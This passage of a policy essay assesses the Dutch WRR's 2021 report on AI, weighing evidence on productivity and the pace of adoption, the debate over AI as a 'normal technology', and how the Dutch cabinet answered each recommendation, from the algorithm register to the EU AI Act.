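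Others disagree about where the economy is on the curve. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms moved into a "harvest phase". Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that the growth in 2024 and 2025 was no "AI miracle" and that it had slowed in 2026. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent rise mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Their explanation is more convincing than the "harvest" account, because few firms were using AI intensively enough to move the national figure. Of all the evidence on the pace of adoption, the productivity figures best fit the WRR's expectation that AI would spread slowly.

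### Self-driving cars

The WRR report describes sceptics who cited the repeated delays to self-driving cars as evidence that AI was overhyped. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had already opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, a year before the report came out. In February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, which is still a small share of the journeys Americans make by car.

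Self-driving cars support the WRR's argument only partly, because for years the main problem was that the cars could not cope with city streets. Public trust and good regulation would not have fixed that. The slow social processes that the WRR described matter more now that the technology works. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point out that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Lawmakers and residents can refuse them city by city, and better software alone will not change that.

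### The effects that people did not foresee

The WRR also expected AI's effects on society to be unpredictable, and this has held up well. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave examples in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Most observers had not expected so many people to use chatbots as companions, or "AI psychosis", delusions that chatbots seem to encourage by agreeing with their users. Many experts had warned that AI would soon manipulate elections, but by then this had not happened in the way they feared.

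The newsletter also discusses the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted year by year how AI would develop up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but those about its social effects mostly were not, as he later conceded. The WRR was rightly cautious about the social effects but too cautious about the technology. This suggests that predicting what AI can do helps less than one might expect in predicting how people will use it.

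### Does the comparison with electricity still hold?

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most detailed recent case that the transition will take decades. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning one like electricity or the internet.

They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and faster invention does not remove the limits on the others. So the rapid progress of AI models since 2022 does not refute their view, and they would not have counted a halt in that progress as support.

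In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because researchers have to watch what a drug does to patients and regulators demand evidence that it is safe. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat this delay as inevitable, and they want to see whether regulators and researchers could make testing faster. But someone has to reform the trials, and a more capable model won't do that by itself.

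The strongest opposing argument is that AI can do research, including research on AI. Patel argues that this will compress many years of progress into one. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the results, and a computer can check much of AI research. For example, developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Patel also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up probably came from its use of AI.

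In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and he does not claim that today's models are already transforming the economy. He notes that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematics problem but cannot do his video editor's job. He expects AI researchers to close such gaps by making as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

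AI may not be able to do this kind of research. When Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Even if Patel is right, his argument is mainly about invention, so the numbers of people and firms using AI are little evidence for or against it. National productivity is a better test. If AI could soon match the best experts in every field, and firms could simply put it to work, productivity should grow far faster than the 2.5% a year that Furman expects.

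Patel's argument must also hold for the later stages, where Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest. The best reason to expect a shortcut there is that AI could do some of the adapting itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a capable AI model could rewrite a firm's software, train its staff and plan the new division of work. That would remove much of the delay inside firms. It would remove less of the delay from clinical trials, courts and voters, where people often want decisions to be slow so that they can keep control of them.

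Both sides have made some concessions. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the comparison with earlier technologies "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI starts to improve itself. This qualification is sensible, but it leaves both the comparison and the WRR's expectation weakest in the case Patel describes.

Someone who doubts Patel's timetable need not expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, eighteen years after ChatGPT's release, whereas electricity took about forty years from the first generating stations to provide half of industry's power.

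## What did the report recommend, and what did the government do?

The WRR made two recommendations for each of its five tasks and a final one on how to organise AI policy. Sheikh and colleagues limited the recommendations to areas where they thought the Dutch government should take more initiative. They expected companies, journalists and universities to do much of the remaining work, and thought people would lose some of their illusions about AI simply by gaining experience with it.

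The government took eleven months to respond. In December 2021 Blok left the substantive response to the next cabinet, partly because the report was long and complex. The cabinet's cover letter is dated 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, so ministers settled their position before the public had encountered the kind of AI that soon dominated the debate.

The table pairs each recommendation with the answer from the cabinet, in Dutch the Kabinet, and with a later development.

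| Recommendation | Cabinet's answer, 2022 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make learning an explicit goal when government uses AI | Agreed; cited training and small projects | By 2025 the interior ministry was turning its guidance on algorithms into an auditable standard |
| 2. Build public "AI literacy", starting with algorithm registers | Agreed; promised a register and eventually a legal duty | 1,424 entries by spring 2026; in 2025 the government shelved the legal duty |
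| 3. Choose a Dutch "AI identity" | Declined to choose domains | In 2023 money still went to cross-sector programmes |
| 4. Train and certify people who work with AI | Agreed on the problem; looked to EU law | An EU duty to train staff from 2025; no general Dutch licence |
| 5. Help civil society organisations deal with AI | Cited existing partnerships and courses | Some took part in talks on a European AI treaty |
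| 6. Organise feedback between developers, users and those affected | Agreed; cited guidelines and the draft AI Act | The final AI Act includes such duties for high-risk systems |
| 7. Draw up a broad legislative agenda | Saw no use in broad choices in advance | The government relied mainly on EU law |
| 8. Legislate on surveillance, dependence on companies and concentrated power | Agreed; preferred to act through the EU | EU laws on digital markets and services took effect |
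| 9. Practise "AI diplomacy", above all within the EU | Agreed; listed existing forums | The Council of Europe adopted its AI treaty in 2024 |
| 10. Defend the country in the "information war" and against "digital dictatorship" | Cited export controls and investment screening | The investment screening law took effect in 2023 |
| Closing: set up an AI coordination centre, backed by a ministerial subcommittee | Chose a committee of civil servants | Ministers again rejected a centre in 2023 |

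### The algorithm register and the childcare benefits scandal

The WRR thought the Dutch government swung between adopting new technology too hastily and being too wary of it. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, the government announced a contact-tracing app before anyone had asked whether doctors and health services would prefer another solution. After scandals over its use of data, it became reluctant to use algorithms at all. The WRR wanted officials to start small, evaluate often and allow for mistakes. It also wanted a public register to show citizens which algorithms the government actually used. Amsterdam already had one, which covered algorithms for parking enforcement and illegal subletting, among others, and explained how officials used the results.

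In the worst of the scandals, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud and demanded back sums that many could not pay. It selected whom to check partly with an algorithm that gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021, and four days later parliament adopted a motion calling for an algorithm register. When the WRR's report came out ten months later, a government strategy already listed a register among its aims.

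In 2022 the cabinet accepted the recommendation and promised to eventually make registration compulsory for government bodies, citing the 2021 motion. The register opened within months. In January 2023 the state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, told MPs that compulsory registration could start in 2024 at the earliest, according to the record of a committee debate in the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023).

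By September 2025 the government had shelved the plan. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), state secretary Van Marum wrote that the time was not right for a legal duty. Van Marum preferred a standard that independent auditors could check, so that the leaders of each public body would have to answer to its elected representatives for the results. Officials who had explored a legal duty expected it to slow things down and require expensive supervision.

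The voluntary Algorithm Register grew from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,000 by September and 1,424 in spring 2026. Some are simple, such as a decision tree that helps the healthcare inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first. But it isn't clear from the total how many algorithms are missing. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024), the government promised in July 2023 that at least the high-risk algorithms would be in the register in 2025. In September 2025, Van Marum was still asking government auditors to test whether the register was complete. Because registration isn't a legal duty, the government may be using algorithms that citizens can't find there.

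Sheikh and colleagues thought registers would add real value only if they got the people who use algorithms talking with the people affected by them. Van Marum reported that public bodies, supervisors and researchers were increasingly using the register, which is welcome, but they are a different audience from the people affected by algorithms.

### Should the Netherlands pick its own domains?

The WRR used the term Dutch "AI identity" for a limited set of domains in which the Netherlands would concentrate on developing and using AI. The argument starts from what Sheikh and colleagues call "enveloping", which means adapting an environment so that a technology can work in it, as countries built roads for cars. Self-driving vehicles, for instance, might need special signs or zones. The market often won't do this and the government can't do it everywhere, so the government has to choose where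 to do it. The WRR suggested sectors where the Dutch economy is strong, such as horticulture and logistics, and those where the government has a special responsibility, such as healthcare. The government could then use its purchasing to create demand in those sectors.

The cabinet declined. It preferred to fund knowledge that several sectors could use, because AI affects so many of them. It kept the phrase "AI identity" but used it to mean the pursuit of "human-centred" AI that is transparent, explainable and doesn't discriminate. That goal is hardly specific to the Netherlands, since almost any European government could claim it.

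General-purpose models have since strengthened the cabinet's case, because lawyers and programmers can now use the same model. Waymo's taxis also drive on ordinary streets, without the special infrastructure that the WRR thought might help. But even a very good model is still of little help to a hospital without usable patient records and clear rules about who controls them, and a greenhouse has different needs. The cabinet also made something of an implicit choice when its reply named energy, healthcare, logistics and the technical industry as sectors where its programmes would apply AI. It did not explain why it had picked those.

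### A licence to work with AI

Sheikh and colleagues doubted that human supervision is an effective safeguard. A driver can't react in time to correct a self-driving car, and people who are used to an algorithm being right stop questioning it. A Dutch police system once sent officers to prevent car theft in parks that did not allow cars, because such thefts tend to happen where people gather. Anyone with common sense would catch that mistake, but others are harder to spot.

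The WRR therefore wanted to certify people as well as products. Only those who work actively with AI or are responsible for its use would need a licence, just as electricians need qualifications but people who switch on a lamp don't. The training would be mostly practical, and would include emergency procedures and regular refresher courses. The line between people who need a licence and ordinary users was clearer in 2021 than it is now, when any office worker can ask a chatbot to draft a decision.

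The cabinet relied largely on the draft AI Act, which would require organisations to have competent, trained people oversee high-risk systems. The cabinet expected later technical standards to define who counts as competent.

Two mathematicians at Delft University of Technology, Marieke Kootte and Vandana Dwarka, thought a licence did not go far enough. They wanted a new profession of "AI engineer", whose members would study human rights as well as code. The liberal MP Rajkowski described their proposal to the Tweede Kamer committee in 2023, and the economic affairs minister, Micky Adriaansens, replied that the Netherlands AI Coalition, a partnership of companies, universities and public bodies, was working on a certificate. From February 2025 the AI Act also required organisations to make sure that staff who use AI know enough about it, but it does not require an exam.

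### Laws about more than the technology

The WRR's advice on legislation was more ambitious. Sheikh and colleagues thought lawmakers concentrated on whether AI systems were reliable and transparent, and neglected the wider effects on society. They wanted something similar to a 1998 Dutch policy paper on the internet, which combined a strategic view with proposals for new and amended laws and a plan of action. They also wanted early action on known gaps such as liability and automated decisions.

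Mission AI argued that regulation would also help AI to spread, because uncertainty about matters such as which data people may use was holding it back. Rajkowski told the Tweede Kamer committee about an AI tool for simple court cases whose developer had obtained every approval, but organisations still didn't dare to share the data needed to test it. Privacy law already allowed the sharing, so the example only partly supports the WRR, and clearer guidance might have helped more than a new law.

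The WRR also wanted legislation to address the power of private companies. Public bodies were becoming dependent on these companies, which might come to know more than the authorities about what happened in public spaces. Much of the internet economy depended on tracking people, and AI would make tracking more effective. A few American companies, among them Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, had the resources to determine which AI gets built. Sheikh and colleagues thought that judging each application separately would not change this. They suggested that the government buy from a wider range of suppliers, speed up changes to competition law and secure control over essential digital facilities, if necessary by building them itself.

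The cabinet fully agreed that power relations in digital markets had to change, but thought action would be most effective at EU level. It considered existing law a solid foundation. It saw no use in making broad choices in advance about how to regulate, because the right instrument depends on the case.

Adriaansens, the minister, was firmer in the debate with the Tweede Kamer committee. When asked whether the Netherlands could protect human rights better than other member states, she said that stricter national rules would be very harmful to the country's position in the long run. Her view is understandable for a small trading nation, but it left little room for the WRR's suggestion that the Netherlands also take steps of its own.

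### How ChatGPT changed the AI Act

The cabinet relied heavily on the EU's AI Act, which had not yet been adopted. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It banned a few uses, set requirements for high-risk ones such as selecting job applicants, and placed no new requirements on most others. The cabinet welcomed the Commission's proposed power to adjust the list of high-risk uses later, as a way to keep the law up to date with the market.

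ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly because it has no single intended use. The same model can write a poem or assess a job application. Member states had already begun to discuss such systems, but ChatGPT made them one of the main disputes in the negotiations, and the final law of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The flexibility that the cabinet had praised was therefore not enough to cover general-purpose models.

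Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them to as late as December 2027, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. The cabinet had been counting on such standards to settle who is competent to oversee an AI system.

The WRR had warned that regulating the technology alone would not be enough. The AI Act's remaining omissions support this warning better than ChatGPT does, because ChatGPT exposed a gap in the rules for the technology itself, which the EU filled with more rules of that kind. The Act has no plan for workers whom AI replaces and does not limit the market power of the companies that build the models. The EU's Digital Markets Act does address market power, but legislators designed it around established services such as search engines and app stores.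 The WRR did not name OpenAI among the dominant companies, but it did name Microsoft, which has since invested billions in OpenAI.

The WRR was right that a law on AI systems would leave large questions open. But a broad Dutch legislative agenda might not have answered them, because the government would have written it in 2022 without knowing about ChatGPT.

### Civil society and the information war

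Sheikh and colleagues noticed that digital rights groups understood AI fairly well, while trade unions, patients' organisations and the tenants' union mostly did not, although AI could harm the people they represent. Developers also heard too little from users of their systems, and even less from the people the systems affected. Sheikh and colleagues gave the childcare benefits scandal as an example of where this can lead, and wanted to make feedback mandatory when the government uses AI.

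The cabinet agreed that feedback was important. It cited the Social Insurance Bank, which was consulting panels of about 250 citizens when it developed and evaluated algorithms. Many of the other measures it listed were already under way.

The cabinet's answer on information warfare was less satisfactory. The WRR wanted the Netherlands to get better at countering foreign disinformation, and asked for the annual Cyber Security Assessment to cover such threats systematically. The cabinet wrote at length about export controls and foreign investment, which matter for the trade in surveillance technology. On disinformation, it said that the assessment covers the subject only in connection with cyber incidents, and that a separate report on hostile states includes it where relevant. Both reports are produced without political direction, so the cabinet was reluctant to promise changes to them. Ministers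 had good reason not to dictate what goes into a threat assessment, but they could still have promised to strengthen the country's defences against disinformation.

### Coordination without a centre

The WRR thought it was too early to create a separate ministry or regulator for AI. Sheikh and colleagues argued that such bodies take a lot of time and money to set up and might duplicate existing ones. A single authority for all algorithms would also need thorough knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and defence.

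Mission AI still called the existing arrangements too fragmented, and proposed a coordination centre as a first step. The centre would bring together ministries, supervisors and executive agencies, and might publish an annual overview of AI in the Netherlands. Because it would have no power to make policy, at least initially, it would need the backing of a ministerial subcommittee, which Computable describes as a meeting where the ministers concerned discuss complicated subjects outside the full cabinet.

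The cabinet set up neither. In the summer of 2022 it had started a committee of senior civil servants from nearly every ministry to discuss digitalisation, and it added regular meetings about AI. Adriaansens told the Tweede Kamer committee that the civil servants' committee, the AI Coalition with its roughly 500 members, and a new directorate for algorithms at the Dutch Data Protection Authority made a centre unnecessary. Van Weerdenburg, an MP for the right-wing PVV, called such arrangements a patchwork and wanted an independent centre that anyone could turn to. Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66 also asked for a centre of expertise.

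The directorate has coordinated the supervision of algorithms that threaten fundamental rights since 2023. Its budget started at €1 million and was due to rise to €3.6 million in 2024. Other supervisors remain responsible for their own fields, which avoids the WRR's objection to an authority that would have to know everything. But a supervisor can't help ministries make policy together, which was the main job of the proposed centre. The civil servants' committee comes closer to doing that, though it doesn't commit ministers to discussing AI with one another.

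### How much of this was the WRR's doing?

Most of the new rules would probably have come even without the WRR. The register stems from the childcare benefits scandal, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act and the laws on digital markets and services before the report appeared. In their agreement of December 2021, the coalition parties promised an algorithm supervisor, only a month after the WRR had advised against a separate regulator for the time being.

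Van Weerdenburg dismissed the cabinet's reply as window dressing and asked why the cabinet had requested advice it was not going to use. Adriaansens said that the cabinet took the recommendations very seriously, but conceded to the Tweede Kamer committee that the government's plans and the WRR's study had developed in parallel, perhaps without enough connection. Rajkowski agreed with the substance of the reply but thought some steps should be taken faster.

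The AI Coalition (NL AIC) fully supported the recommendations and found that they closely matched goals it had set two years earlier. This suggests that some of the advice was already familiar to people in the field. The coalition's manager, Kees van der Klauw, was also one of the experts the WRR had consulted.

The clearest sign of the report's direct influence is that the cabinet presented its new meetings to coordinate policy between ministries as a way to carry out the WRR's advice. Politicians also adopted the WRR's vocabulary. In the 2023 debate, Dekker-Abdulaziz called AI a system technology and recited the slogans that the WRR had attached to its five tasks. Ministers cited the report in written answers to the Tweede Kamer about ChatGPT in schools, and promised to watch such broadly applicable AI closely. A year later, in January 2024, the government published a separate vision on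 generative AI. By then, ChatGPT had given ministers another reason to take AI seriously, so it is hard to tell how much the WRR influenced them.
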